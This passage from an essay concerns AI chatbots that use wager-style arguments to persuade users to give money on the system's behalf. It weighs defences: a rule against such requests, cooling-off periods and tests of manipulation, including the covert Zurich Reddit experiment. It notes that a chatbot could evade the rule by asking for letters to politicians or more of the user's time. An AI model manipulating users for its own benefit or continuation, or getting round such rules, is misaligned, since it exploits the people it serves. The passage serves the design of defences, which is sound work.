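Developers and regulators can also restrict actions that are easy to observe. For example, a rule that no AI system may ask a user for money on its own behalf would stop the $1,000 appeal without anyone having to decide whether the appeal is sound. A program could check for breaches of this rule, and for conversations in which the user says a claim is very unlikely and the system responds by naming a larger stake. This gives defenders something to measure, which Dai thought they lacked.

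Such a rule would also silence a system that did need help. Developers could reduce this harm by giving models another outlet, such as a channel to researchers outside the company who would not gain from the payments. The rule is easy to evade if it covers only requests for money, because a chatbot could instead ask the user to write to a politician or spend more time with it.

A cooling-off period protects people after they have agreed. Consumers in the EU generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, though a gift to a chatbot may not count as a purchase. Two weeks may be too short for the persuasion to wear off, but it gives the user time to ask the company about the saved copy and talk to someone who hasn't heard the argument. Researchers can test such a delay by counting how many people cancel and asking them months later whether they are glad of their choice, which doesn't require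 labelling any argument.

### The ethics of running the tests

Tests would be most realistic if people didn't know they were taking part. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this in 2024 and 2025 on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their views. Without telling the members, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments, some written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. When members and moderators learned of the experiment, they objected strongly, and the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

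Consent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People who know they are in a study of manipulation will be on their guard, so researchers usually describe the study vaguely and explain it afterwards. They can tell participants in a study of conspiracy theories which claims were false, but after a study of wagers about souls, they can't honestly say that the conclusion was false. They can say who wrote the argument, that the probability was invented and that the payment saved nobody, and return the money, but some participants may still worry about the soul.

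That worry is a reason to leave out threats of eternal punishment, and to exclude people with a history of religious delusions, even though they may be among those who most need protection. It is also a reason to contact participants again some weeks later. A study that tries to shift someone's faith needs more justification than one about tax policy, because a person's marriage, friends and community may depend on it.

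The results can also do harm, because a trial that compares 50 wordings of the $1,000 appeal ranks them by how well they work, and an operator could use that ranking as it stands. Researchers can publish the design, the ratios and the performance of the safeguard, and share the most effective appeals only with people who are building defences. Outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the sound and unsound arguments were equally well written. This matters because a safeguard can appear to distinguish between them simply because the unsound arguments were clumsier.
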